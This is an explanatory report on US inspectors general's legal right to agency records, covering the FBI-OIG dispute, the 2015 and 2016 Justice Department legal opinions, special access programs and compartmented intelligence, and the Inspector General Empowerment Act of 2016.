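# Inspector General Access to Special Access Programs and Compartmented Intelligence

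## Inspectors general, secret programs and what "access" means

An inspector general (IG) heads an office of inspector general (OIG), an independent audit and investigation office inside a US federal agency. The OIG works mostly from the agency's own files and interviews with its employees, and reports to both the agency head and Congress. Its inspectors need to see records that the agency may prefer to keep to itself. Where the agency's work is secret, they also have to get past security rules that keep out almost everyone, including most people with a high clearance.

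### Why Congress created inspectors general

A few agencies had something like an IG by the early 1960s, but the modern design originated at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak audit and investigative units. A House committee proposed putting those units under a single official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs, and Congress created the post in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act) extended the model to 12 agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to end the conflict of interest that arose when auditors worked for the officials whose programs they audited. Seventy federal bodies now have a statutory IG. The Justice Department, whose IG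 figures heavily in the history of access disputes, came under the IG Act only in 1988.

IGs do three main kinds of work. An audit usually covers a whole program across many offices. An evaluation, which some offices call an inspection, tends to look at one aspect of a program or one site. An investigation pursues suspected misconduct by particular people and can end in prosecution or dismissal. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the IG audited waiting times across a regional network of medical centers, inspected access to care at a single center, and investigated employees at one center for allegedly manipulating waiting times to meet scheduling goals.

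An IG can recommend changes but cannot order them or take over a program, so the office's influence comes from its findings and its reports. Twice a year, the IG sends a summary of its work to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass it to the relevant committees of Congress and may add comments but not alter it. The IG reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. People in the field call this a seven-day letter. The agency head exercises "general supervision" over the IG but in most cases may not stop an audit or investigation, with exceptions for national security and similar grounds.

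Several of these offices routinely deal with secret programs. The Defense Department has a department-wide IG, and four intelligence agencies inside it have their own: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. The IGs of the CIA and of the intelligence community as a whole work under separate statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence community IG must certify to Congress whether the office has had "full and direct access to all information" relevant to its functions.

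### The promise of "all records"

The original IG Act authorized each IG to see "all records" available to the agency, along with other material such as audits, reports and internal recommendations. The only limit in the clause itself was that the material had to relate to programs and operations within the IG's responsibilities, and there was no exception for classified material. The clause did not expressly order agencies to hand anything over, but *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) treats that duty as implied. That opinion came from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself. Congress rewrote the clause in 2016, and the current version is section 406 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code.

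In *Testimony of Danielle Brian* (2015), the director of the Project On Government Oversight, a private watchdog group, argued for reading "all" literally, because an IG who has to negotiate with agency leaders for records is in effect asking permission to do the job. Brian also argued that secret programs are particularly prone to waste, fraud and abuse. She gave no figures, but the reasoning is plausible, since fewer outsiders can notice such problems.

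An IG has limited means of enforcing this right against a federal agency. An IG can subpoena documents from a contractor, for example, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. For documents held by federal agencies, however, the IG Act requires "procedures other than subpoenas". An IG who thinks the agency has unreasonably refused a record must report the refusal to the agency head, who may be the person behind it. Beyond that, the IG must rely mostly on publicity and pressure from Congress. In September 2013 the IG of the Environmental Protection Agency, who also oversees the Chemical Safety Board, sent a seven-day letter because the board was withholding emails among its senior officials. The IG was eventually able to carry out the inquiry, but Brian cited the case as an example of the delay that such disputes cause.

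### Three kinds of protected record

Congress has also passed laws that forbid officials to disclose certain records except in listed circumstances. OLC's 2015 opinion addressed a Justice Department dispute that centered on three of these laws.

The first protects grand jury material. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure bars government attorneys and certain others from disclosing "a matter occurring before the grand jury" unless an exception applies. A court can punish a knowing violation as contempt.

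Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, also known as the Federal Wiretap Act, governs wiretap contents. Congress passed it after the Supreme Court held that electronic surveillance is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Under Title III, investigators may intercept calls and electronic messages with a court order, but an officer who learns the contents may disclose them only as the statute permits. Unlawful disclosure can lead to discipline, civil damages and sometimes criminal penalties.

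The remaining category is consumer credit data that the FBI obtains by national security letter. These letters request information for a counterterrorism or intelligence investigation, and the FBI can issue them without a judge's approval. Section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs letters to credit bureaus. It forbids the FBI to disclose the information it obtains, except as the statute allows, and violations can lead to civil damages and disciplinary action.

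An IG who oversees the FBI and federal prosecutors will run into all three. Brian told the Senate that the Justice Department OIG had used grand jury material and other sensitive records in several reviews, including those of the firing of US attorneys and of the President's Surveillance Program. An official who gives such a record to an inspector may be obeying the IG Act while breaking another law that carries personal penalties.

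### Clearances, need to know and special access programs

Classification is a separate system that rests mainly on presidential orders rather than disclosure statutes. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets uniform rules for classifying and safeguarding national security information. It defines three levels by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level.

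A person who is eligible for access must also have a need to know before seeing a particular document. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) defines need to know as a determination that the recipient requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. For ordinary classified information, the person who holds it makes that determination, according to a briefing pamphlet for cleared employees posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. This is a sensible precaution against spies, but it is awkward for inspectors because the holder may be the person under inspection.

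A special access program (SAP) is an additional set of security controls, stricter than those normal for the classification level, that limits information to people approved by name. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials use SAP controls when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary safeguards are insufficient, or when a statute requires them. Strictly speaking, "SAP" refers to the controls rather than the weapon or operation they protect, and several projects can share one SAP. The Defense Department arranges its SAPs in tiers, from broad "umbrellas" down through compartments and sub-compartments. The Department of Energy has its own definition of a SAP, so SAPs are not limited to the military.

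SAPs also differ in how much the government admits about them. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out the following types:

- **Acknowledged SAP:** the government admits that the program exists but classifies its details.
- **Unacknowledged SAP:** the program's existence is itself secret from anyone without authorization. Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket program, was once in this category, as the Federation of American Scientists has noted.
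- **Waived SAP:** an unacknowledged SAP that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from standard reporting to Congress, on the ground that such reporting would harm national security.

A waiver reduces the number of people in Congress who are told about a SAP, but some are still told. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids the Defense Department to start a SAP until 30 days after it has notified the defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees and their defense subcommittees. It also calls for annual reports on costs and milestones, although a note in the Code lists those requirements for termination at the end of 2021. When the Secretary waives part of a required report, the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee still receive the withheld information. Under the 2024 instruction, the chairs, ranking members and staff directors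 of the defense and intelligence committees, plus one security manager, have access to waived SAPs. Waivers matter for IGs because many of their reviews begin with a request from Congress, and people who don't know about a program can't request a review of it.

Intelligence agencies have a parallel system. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence, typically about sources and methods, that officials divide into compartments, each needing its own approval. People store and discuss it in specially accredited rooms. The Director of National Intelligence also has an office for "controlled access programs", the intelligence counterpart of defense SAPs. "Compartmented intelligence" here covers both. AcqNotes' *Special Access Program*, a reference page on defense acquisition, describes the control systems for sensitive compartmented information as perhaps the best-known intelligence SAPs.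 The defense and intelligence systems are similar, but different officials control admission to each, and approval for a defense SAP does not carry over to an intelligence compartment.

Suppose an auditor with a current Top Secret clearance works in a secure building that houses two Top Secret SAPs, and she has been briefed on only one. The other is in a separate room, because the Department of Defense requires a separate area when compartmented programs share a facility and not everyone there has been briefed on all of them. She may not enter that room, even though her clearance is high enough for everything in it.

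To enter, she would have to be "read in", meaning formally admitted to the program. Someone already in the program must nominate her, and an access approval authority, the official who decides whether a person may join a particular program, must accept that she has a need to know. She must then meet the program's vetting requirements, receive a briefing and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Department of Defense recognizes oversight as a reason for admission, since it requires that a candidate contribute to the program's "execution or oversight". But if the second program were unacknowledged, she might never learn that it existed.

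### Four questions about access

The word "access" therefore has two quite different uses. In the IG Act it means an office's right to records. In the Defense Department it means a named person's status, to the point that the Department of Defense writes of a candidate being "accessed to" a SAP. A claim that inspectors "have access" to secret programs can be true in one sense and false in the other. It helps to separate four questions:

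1. Does the law give the inspector a right to the record?
2. If so, may a senior official lawfully block the inquiry or withhold the record anyway?
3. Have officials read the inspector in to the program that holds the record?
4. Does the inspector know that the program or record exists?

The answers can differ. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2015 opinion, for instance, addressed whether the law permitted the Justice Department to disclose protected records to its IG. It expressly left open whether the department could lawfully withhold records that it was free to disclose. The Attorney General also has a separate statutory power to halt some of the IG's inquiries, and would have kept it even if the IG had won a legal right to the records.

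Being read in is separate from having a legal right to a file or the agency head's consent. An IG may have both before any of the IG's staff are read in and can enter the room where the file is kept. Even an inspector who has been read in may not see everything beneath the program. Approval for a higher tier of the Defense Department's SAP structure normally carries down to lower tiers, but the director of the department's special access program central office (SAPCO), which administers SAPs, can make exceptions.

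Inspectors general may not know that a program exists, and this is probably the hardest problem to fix by statute. The IG Act's procedure for denied records starts when an agency refuses or fails to meet a request, and an inspector general who has never heard of a program will not request its records.

The sections below first cover the legal right of access, through the 2015 opinion and the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, and the powers agency heads keep to stop an inquiry. They then cover admission to SAPs and compartmented intelligence, and the problem of finding out what exists. The later sections compare the rules with what inspectors have actually obtained, then apply the results to a secret government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

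## The Justice Department dispute and the 2015 legal opinion

For its first 22 years, the Justice Department (DOJ) OIG received grand jury testimony, wiretap contents and credit records when it needed them for a review. The FBI began refusing to provide them in 2010. The dispute lasted until July 2015, when the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the IG Act did not override the laws that keep such records secret. The OIG eventually got the records it needed in each disputed review. The main effects were delay and the loss of the OIG's claim to see this material without permission.

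### Access before 2010

Attorney General Janet Reno extended the OIG's jurisdiction in 1994 to misconduct by the department's law enforcement agents, except those of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). John Ashcroft added those two agencies in 2001, and Congress later put the changes into law. Michael Horowitz (2014), then the department's IG, argued in his testimony *Obstructing Oversight* that Reno and Ashcroft must have expected inspectors to see grand jury and wiretap records, since law enforcement agents regularly work with such records.

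The Office of the Inspector General (OIG) counted ten or more major reviews in which it had received at least one of the three kinds of protected record. Some of these records came directly from the FBI, which supplied credit data for the OIG's 2007 and 2008 reviews of national security letters. For a 2003 review of how the FBI had handled the espionage of Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, the bureau gave the OIG access to its investigative files without screening them first. Senior FBI and department lawyers took part in several of these decisions to provide records.

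### The material witness review

The best-documented delay affected a review of the use of the material witness statute, which lets the government arrest and hold a person whose testimony it needs in a criminal case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials faced allegations that they were using the statute to detain people they regarded as suspects. The OIG opened its review in November 2009. It needed grand jury records because the government had held most of these witnesses to testify before grand juries.

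This account comes from an OIG summary attached to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Conyers (2014). They were the ranking minority members of the two judiciary committees, and both had voted for the IG Act in 1978. Between February and September 2010, the department's National Security Division and three US attorneys' offices gave the OIG grand jury material. In August the OIG asked the FBI for its files on the first of 13 witnesses. In October the FBI's lawyers replied that secrecy rules prohibited the bureau from sharing grand jury material. They also claimed a right to withhold wiretap contents, tax and medical information, material from foreign governments, the identities of informants and several other categories. The FBI then insisted on checking every requested case file and email page by page before release.

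The department found a partial workaround in July 2011. Congress had added an exception to grand jury secrecy for foreign intelligence in 2001, and the department decided that a government attorney could use it to release material for this review. But the FBI continued to screen some of the files and redact grand jury passages. An attorney in the National Security Division, which was one of the offices under review, then examined the pages again and returned them to the FBI, which removed the redactions that the exception made unnecessary. The OIG considered this process pointless because every grand jury record it wanted came from a terrorism investigation.

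The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department's Use of the Material Witness Statute* (2014) came out in September 2014, nearly five years after the review began and four years after the request to the FBI. The FBI restricted the review for years. Its refusal blocked access to its grand jury material for at least nine months, from October 2010 to July 2011, and the double screening added to the delay. The total delay is harder to estimate because the review was broad and would probably have taken a long time anyway. The review largely cleared the department. In the cases it examined in depth, the office found no indication that officials had used the statute as a pretext.

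### Permission from the top

Other reviews ran into the same objections. Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, listed challenges to access in two investigations of alleged retaliation against FBI whistleblowers and in reviews of the DEA's confidential sources, the department's handling of sexual misconduct, information sharing before the Boston Marathon bombing, and Operation Fast and Furious, a firearms trafficking investigation by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Some of the delays lasted months. In the third review of national security letters, the FBI objected to providing a type of credit data it had provided for the first two.

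The department's workaround allowed the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General to grant permission, but only after finding that the review would help them manage the department. This condition had some legal logic because the secrecy laws allow disclosure for certain law enforcement purposes, and a review that helps senior officials supervise law enforcement arguably serves one of them.

Horowitz acknowledged that the officials had granted every request and had promised to keep doing so, but objected that the IG Act already entitled him to the records and that asking the leadership of the agency under review compromised his independence. Each request also took up his and his staff's time, and a future Attorney General might be less willing to grant them. He pointed out that the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers and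 lacks an IG's statutory independence, received grand jury and wiretap material without this process.

An Attorney General who uses the statutory power to stop an IG's inquiry must give written reasons, which then go to Congress. Grassley and Conyers complained that the department had reversed this procedure, so that the Attorney General wrote a letter to permit access rather than to refuse it. Officials could then hold up a review indefinitely, without Congress hearing of it, by not answering a request. This objection seems right, and it is stronger than the general appeal to independence because the workaround disabled a specific safeguard.

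OLC received a request for an opinion on the legal question in 2011, but a letter from Deputy Attorney General James Cole ended that attempt in March 2012. Cole made a new request in May 2014. While OLC was working on its answer, Congress added a rider, section 218, to the department's fiscal year 2015 spending law to improve the OIG's access. The FBI did not change its position, and the OIG reported four failures to provide timely access under the new provision. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2015), the FBI announced a day before the final deadline for one request from this period that it would miss the deadline and wanted more time to screen emails for grand jury, wiretap and credit information.

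### What the secrecy laws already allowed

When two statutes appear to conflict, lawyers first try to read them so that both apply. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore began with the exceptions in the three secrecy laws, to see how much the department could already share under them.

Title III, the wiretap law, lets one "investigative or law enforcement officer" disclose intercepted communications to another when this is appropriate to the official duties of either. OLC had decided in 1990 that the OIG's agents, including its auditors, count as investigative officers because they can investigate crimes such as bribery by department employees. The 2015 dispute was over the meaning of "official duties". The OIG argued that giving it wiretap contents would always qualify, because department employees have a duty to cooperate with the IG. OLC rejected this. In a 2000 opinion about sharing wiretaps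 with intelligence agencies, it had concluded that the phrase covers only duties related to law enforcement. OLC thought Congress was unlikely to have intended a looser reading, which would let a government lawyer with both criminal and civil cases obtain wiretap evidence for use in a civil suit.

OLC then gave the OIG much of what it wanted on narrower grounds. Senior officials enforce the law partly by supervising agents and setting policy, and the OIG's reviews help them do it. Department officers may therefore give wiretap contents directly to the OIG for three kinds of work:

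- investigations of crimes by department employees, contractors or grantees;
- misconduct inquiries with a reasonable prospect of uncovering a crime;
- reviews of how the department prevents, investigates or prosecutes crime.

A routine financial audit is none of these. Better bookkeeping may help the FBI catch criminals, but a financial audit does not examine the FBI's investigative methods. OLC worried that accepting such a remote connection would leave the limit in Title III with almost no effect.

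Rule 6(e) allows disclosure of grand jury material to "an attorney for the government" for use in that attorney's duty, and the OIG argued that its own lawyers qualified. OLC had advised in 1984 that OPR's lawyers probably did, and a federal judge in Oklahoma had accepted the same argument for the OIG in 1998, at the department's own request. OLC nevertheless decided that the term covers only lawyers who could conduct a prosecution. The IG Act bars the Attorney General from giving an IG any of the department's operating responsibilities, including prosecution, so an OIG lawyer could not be assigned a criminal case to prosecute, as an OPR lawyer in principle could. OLC noted that the Oklahoma orders were a page long, did not analyze the term and bound nobody outside the case.

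This is a sound reading of the rule, but it has an odd result. Because Congress kept IGs out of prosecution to protect their independence, they lost an access route that remained open to a less independent office.

The OIG could still use another exception, which lets a government attorney share grand jury material with any government personnel the attorney "considers necessary to assist" in enforcing federal criminal law. OLC read "necessary" to mean useful, so a prosecutor could share material to help with a prosecution, and a senior official could share it for a review that would help in supervising criminal law enforcement. The attorney must actually decide that the disclosure is necessary in this sense, give the court the names of the recipients and certify that they know of their duty of secrecy. Routine financial audits again fall outside the exception, as do inquiries aimed mainly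 at recovering money through a civil suit.

Section 626, the credit law, forbids the FBI to send the data "outside of the Federal Bureau of Investigation" except in narrow circumstances. The OIG argued that it was not an outsider because it belonged to the same department as the FBI. OLC answered that Congress had written "Federal Bureau of Investigation", not "Department of Justice". But the law allows disclosure to other federal agencies when necessary for the "approval or conduct" of a foreign counterintelligence investigation, and OLC took this to include general supervision of such investigations. An OIG review of how the FBI uses national security letters would qualify, but a financial audit of the FBI's counterintelligence units probably would not.

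These readings were fairly generous to the OIG. *United States v. Sells Engineering*, the Supreme Court's main decision on the grand jury exceptions, contains language suggesting that an attorney may share material only for particular criminal cases. OLC acknowledged this but doubted that the Court would apply it to supervision of the department. It also found that the department could properly have disclosed wiretap contents in all three reviews that prompted the original request for an opinion, which concerned material witnesses, Fast and Furious and national security letters. The opinion therefore gives little support to the refusals that led to it. The FBI had a better case for withholding grand jury records, since an attorney has to authorize each disclosure, but a senior official could have done that at the outset.

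### Why "all records" was not enough

Some OIG work still fell outside the exceptions, so OLC had to decide whether the IG Act's right to "all records" overrode the secrecy laws for that work. It relied on two rules of interpretation.

Under the clear statement rule, courts do not assume that Congress has overridden certain protections unless it plainly says so. OLC drew on *Illinois v. Abbott & Associates*, a 1983 case in which state attorneys general sought grand jury files under an antitrust statute. The Supreme Court refused, and added that it would not infer that Congress had relaxed a rule as deeply rooted as grand jury secrecy. OLC had since applied similar reasoning to wiretaps, tax returns and census answers. It had also concluded that grand jury secrecy still applied despite a law entitling the Director of Central Intelligence to "all intelligence" bearing on national security.

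Under the other rule, a specific statute normally prevails over a general one, whichever came first. The IG Act covers all of an agency's records, while each secrecy law covers a narrow class of records and specifies who may receive them and for what purpose. OLC thought it unrealistic to suppose that Congress would write such detailed conditions and then waive them through a general clause in another statute.

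The OIG replied that the word "all" was clear enough. OLC cited *Raygor v. Regents of the University of Minnesota* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a statute letting federal courts hear "all other claims" related to a case was not clear enough to override the states' immunity from suit.

The OIG's best textual argument came from a contrast within the IG Act. An IG may request information from other federal agencies, and Congress told those agencies to comply so far as practicable and "not in contravention of any existing statutory restriction". Congress attached no such condition to an IG's access to the records of the IG's own agency, and the omission looks deliberate. OLC called the argument plausible and said it might succeed in a different context, but it was an inference, and the clear statement rule requires more. OLC also suggested that Congress may have mentioned statutes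 only because it had listed practical difficulties and agency regulations as limits on other agencies' duty to help, and did not want to imply that statutes did not count.

OLC also made the weaker argument that the clause telling an IG to report records "unreasonably refused" could imply that some refusals are reasonable. The OIG had already offered a more natural explanation, that the wording spares IGs from reporting every trivial lapse. The OIG also argued that Congress meant the Attorney General's power to stop certain inquiries to be the only way to keep records from it. OLC replied that this power and the secrecy laws cover different material. For instance, an informant's identity may have no statutory protection, while the Attorney General may be unable to withhold wiretap contents unrelated to any open case or other sensitive matter.

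If one accepts the clear statement rule, this part of the opinion is hard to fault. The IG Act mentioned neither wiretaps nor grand juries, and it lacked a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law", which Congress had used in other access statutes. The case for applying the rule with full force is less clear. In *Abbott* the Court relied mainly on the words "to the extent permitted by law" in the antitrust statute, and the IG Act's access clause had no such words. OLC had never before applied the rule to section 626, and it claimed only "a strong argument" for doing so.

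OLC's requirement of explicit permission from Congress is also in some tension with its own discussion of the exceptions. OLC reasoned there that giving grand jury material to the OIG for a review of law enforcement would not discourage witnesses from testifying or tempt prosecutors to misuse the grand jury. If so, disclosure to an IG threatens the purposes of secrecy less than most other disclosures do, and one might reasonably accept less explicit permission. OLC's precedents offered little support for relaxing the rule in this way, but a court might have been more willing to do so.

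### What Congress intended in 1978

OLC looked to the legislative history for confirmation. The Senate committee's report on the IG Act described the access clause as a broad mandate, "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes, such as the Privacy Act". The House had passed a version that would have lifted certain Privacy Act limits for IGs, but the Senate removed that provision. Its committee explained that IGs should obtain personal information through the Privacy Act's exemptions and procedures.

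The OIG argued that "subject to" might refer to what an IG does with records after receiving them. OLC pointed out that the sentence appears in a passage about access, and that the committee report deals with later disclosure separately. OLC's reading is more persuasive. But the same report said that "all information within the agency would be available" to an IG, because the Privacy Act exempts sharing within an agency. The committee apparently believed that IGs would have to obey other statutes, but that the Privacy Act would not restrict their access to agency information. Its report says much less about what should happen when a secrecy law does block an IG's access.

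The history therefore modestly supports OLC's conclusion. That conclusion did not depend on the history, because OLC had already found that the text lacked a clear statement.

### The section 218 spending rider

Section 218 barred the department from using that year's funds to deny the IG timely access to all records, unless "in accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the IG Act. Section 6(a) was the access clause. The drafting was unfortunate, because it was not obvious what an express limitation of that clause would be. OLC considered three possibilities:

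- **Only limits found in section 6(a) itself or referring to it by name.** This would have wiped out the Attorney General's power to stop inquiries, and even the OIG did not argue for it.
- **Any law that expressly addresses disclosure to the IG.** This would have preserved the Attorney General's power but not the three secrecy laws, which never mention IGs. The OIG favored this reading.
- **Any explicit secrecy law that, properly interpreted, restricts access under section 6(a).** This would have left all three secrecy laws in force.

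OLC chose the last of these. It conceded that the OIG's reading was plausible and consistent with events, since Horowitz had complained about these records to a Senate appropriations subcommittee several months before the rider passed. But courts presume very strongly that a spending law does not change other legislation. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to treat continued funding for a project as an exception to the Endangered Species Act. OLC added that the rider still had some effect under OLC's own reading, because it required timely access, obliged the OIG to report failures to the appropriations committees within five days and exposed officials to penalties for misusing funds.

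This step is the least convincing as an ordinary reading of the text. Calling the wiretap law an "express limitation of section 6(a)" makes sense only if one already accepts OLC's view of how the two statutes interact, which OLC published seven months after Congress passed the rider. Few people would have guessed this meaning from the rider's words or the events that led to it. The step holds only because the presumption about spending laws is so strong. Congress tried a more explicit rider, section 540, in the following year's spending law.

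### One wiretap, two reviews

Suppose the FBI has recorded a drug trafficker's calls under a court order and hired a company to transcribe them. The OIG opens a review of whether agents followed wiretap rules, such as the duty to avoid recording irrelevant conversations, and asks for the recordings.

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title III, the FBI agent who has the recordings may give them to the OIG without asking anyone in the department's leadership. The agent is a law enforcement officer, the OIG's staff are investigative officers, and the review relates to law enforcement because it concerns how the department investigates crime.

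The next month, the OIG starts a routine audit of the transcription contract. Its auditors want to compare the company's invoices with the length and content of the same recordings. The auditors still count as investigative officers, but checking invoices probably has too little to do with law enforcement to satisfy Title III. The OIG's right to "all records" does not override Title III because it contains no clear statement to that effect, and the spending rider does not override it either. The agent must withhold the recordings, and could face discipline or a lawsuit for sharing them.

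If the auditors find signs that the company deliberately billed for work it never did, they can open an investigation of suspected contractor fraud, and the agent may then disclose the recordings. But the auditors might have needed the recordings to notice the fraud. The opinion therefore works tolerably well once inspectors suspect a crime, but less well while they are still looking for one.

Even in the review of wiretap practice, OLC decided only that the agent *may* disclose the recordings. It did not decide whether the agent could withhold them, because Cole had asked only whether disclosure would be lawful. Given the duty that OLC found implied in the IG Act, an official who refused would presumably need some other legal ground, but the opinion contained no ruling that the OIG could use against such an official.

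### Does "all" mean all?

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which represents the federal IGs, protested the opinion in a letter attached to Horowitz's August 2015 testimony. Horowitz chaired the council, so the letter is not independent of his views, but dozens of other IGs signed it, including those of the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office and the acting IG of the CIA. The council considered the wording of the IG Act unequivocal, and had told OLC in 2014 that the only limits on the Justice Department IG's access were those in the section on the Attorney General's power to stop inquiries. *All Means All*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight, reported that Paul Light, a scholar of the Act's legislative record, called the opinion "absolutely wrong" in testimony. Former Senator John Glenn, an architect of the Act, wrote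 to Congress that IGs were entitled to unfettered access.

Glenn's letter shows how someone who helped write the Act understood it, but a recollection 37 years later is weak evidence of what Congress enacted. Past practice is a stronger argument. Grassley and Conyers had asked OLC how the FBI could have lawfully supplied grand jury records before 2010 if secrecy rules prohibited it. OLC did not answer directly, but its reading of the exceptions largely explains the earlier disclosures, because many of those reviews concerned law enforcement and would have qualified. Past practice therefore does not show that the IG Act overrides the secrecy laws.

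In *Statement of the Honorable Brian D. Miller*, Brian Miller (2015) drew on his nine years as IG of the General Services Administration. He was less concerned about OLC's legal analysis than about its results, which he thought made for bad policy. Separating the legal question from the policy question is probably the best approach. OLC had a defensible reading of unclear statutes, and it said that it was not deciding what access the OIG ought to have.

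### The agency under review decides

Horowitz mainly objected that department employees would now decide in every case whether he could have the records. Grassley (2015) likewise wrote that the opinion and the department's later guidance forced the IG to get agency permission. Miller thought this was backwards, since an IG would ask for a record only after judging it necessary.

In *Inspector General Access* (2015), a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the U.S. Department of Justice replied that the old workaround was over and the OIG no longer needed the leadership's approval for wiretap or credit records. Any qualified officer could hand over wiretap contents, and any FBI employee could hand over credit data, if the review met an objective standard. Grand jury material did require a prosecutor's decision, but the same was true for the FBI and other investigators. Deputy Attorney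 General Sally Yates sent instructions to this effect throughout the department a week after the opinion.

The department is right that this was an improvement on asking the Attorney General, but Horowitz is also right that somebody in the agency still had to judge the nature of his review before releasing anything. Officials making that judgment have good reason to be cautious, because they may face penalties for disclosing too much, and an IG can do little to them for improperly withholding records. The comparison with the FBI is also limited, because the FBI does not usually want grand jury records to investigate the prosecutor's own department.

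Miller and Horowitz both feared that whistleblowers would keep quiet. Miller imagined an FBI agent who wants to report mishandling of wiretaps and needs to show the OIG an example, which he thought would now be improper. He probably overstated the effect of the opinion, which lets any department officer disclose wiretap contents for a review of how the department investigates crime. But the agent would have to work that out alone, perhaps before any review existed, and many people would not risk their careers on it.

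The statistics the department cited in its defense do not resolve the dispute. Over the previous year, the FBI had given the OIG nearly 400,000 pages of documents and 136,000 emails in response to 118 requests. The department said it knew of no case in which the OIG had sought the three kinds of record and not received them, and it estimated that they made up a very small part of what the OIG requested. Grassley replied that the figures "don't equal A-L-L", according to POGO. The totals also don't show how quickly the FBI produced the records, and timing had been the main problem since 2010. When the department testified, the FBI was still processing 1,325 email attachments from one of the four requests that the OIG had reported under the rider.

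The Washington Times (2015) reported that when Grassley asked whether the OIG had ever improperly released sensitive information, neither the FBI's witness nor the department's could think of an instance. Their answers have little bearing on what the statutes meant, but they matter a good deal for what Congress should do, because the delays in giving records to the OIG were documented, while the privacy harms from doing so were hypothetical.

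### Other agencies

The council also warned that other agencies would copy the Justice Department. OLC had said it expressed no view on other secrecy laws, but it set out a test for analyzing them, based on whether the law protects highly sensitive information, whether it is more specific than the IG Act, and whether Congress has clearly authorized disclosure to IGs. Any agency's lawyers could apply that test. According to Horowitz, preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws with restrictions on disclosure.

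Some agencies had restricted their IGs' access before the opinion. The Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board cited legal privileges or other statutes. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce refused to provide records because disclosure might violate another law. They relied on guidance that they attributed to OLC, and the IG could not complete an audit. Miller recalled that a new lawyer at his old agency had once withheld documents as privileged until the general counsel corrected him. He also recalled that managers had delayed audits by making his staff show a "need to know" before they could read agency databases.

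These cases suggest that the opinion would have strengthened an existing practice more than it created a new one. They also show that the harm could have been much greater than the Justice Department's figures imply, because nearly all agencies hold information that a statute requires them to keep confidential, even though few hold wiretap recordings.

Both sides sought a remedy in legislation. The department promised to work with the OIG on a bill, and the council proposed that no restriction should apply to an IG unless the law containing it expressly said so. OLC had observed that the IG Act lacked the words "notwithstanding any other law", and Miller recommended that Congress add such language. Congress did so in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016.

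## The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016

Congress overrode the 2015 opinion in two steps. In December 2015 it passed a spending restriction that lifted the secrecy laws for the rest of one fiscal year, and a year later it put nearly the same wording into the IG Act. Most IGs now have a right to their own agency's records, and few other statutes can limit that right. But Congress also strengthened the power of several agency heads to withhold information and gave IGs no way to enforce their right in court.

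### The section 540 rider

A week after the 2015 opinion, Senators Barbara Mikulski and Richard Shelby of the Appropriations Committee told the Justice Department in a letter that OLC had misread section 218, their first rider. Grassley later read the letter aloud in the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Unanimous Consent Request* (2015). Because the letter could not change the text of section 218, Congress wrote a new rider.

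Section 540 became law on December 18, 2015. It barred agencies from using that year's funds to deny an IG timely access to records "under any provision of law", except one that "expressly refers to the Inspector General and expressly limits" the IG's access. It covered the Justice Department's IG and the other IGs funded by the same spending law.

The department asked OLC in March 2016 whether it could now disclose grand jury, wiretap and credit records to its IG. OLC answered on April 27, nearly seven months into the fiscal year, in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016). This time it agreed with the OIG, concluding that until the fiscal year ended on September 30, the department "may (and must)" disregard the three secrecy laws when giving records to the OIG.

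OLC first explained how a limit on spending could require disclosure. It reasoned that withholding a record always costs money, if only for an employee's time or a computer's electricity. If an employee's salary came from an earlier year's funds, OLC said, the OIG could take its request to a supervisor paid from current funds, who would have to obtain the records and hand them over.

The clear statement rule, which had counted against the OIG in 2015, now supported its access. Section 540 expressly addressed conflicts with other laws, and OLC compared its wording to "notwithstanding any other law", a phrase it had previously accepted as overriding other laws. The rider's single exception would also have been largely pointless if other secrecy laws still applied. Title III mentions IGs only once, in requiring an agency head who decides not to discipline someone for a wiretap violation to give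 the IG the reasons. The Attorney General kept the power to stop certain inquiries because the statute that creates that power names the IG.

The rider also gave officials a personal reason not to withhold records, which could weigh against an FBI employee's worry about the penalties for disclosing a wiretap. The Anti-Deficiency Act provides for discipline, and in willful cases criminal penalties, when officials spend money in ways Congress has forbidden. OLC warned that withholding these records might well violate the Act.

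### The right of access, clause by clause

The *Inspector General Empowerment Act*, signed on December 16, 2016, made the formula permanent. The access clause is now section 406(a)(1) of Title 5. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IG Act governs 63 of the 70 statutory IGs, but not those of the CIA or the intelligence community.

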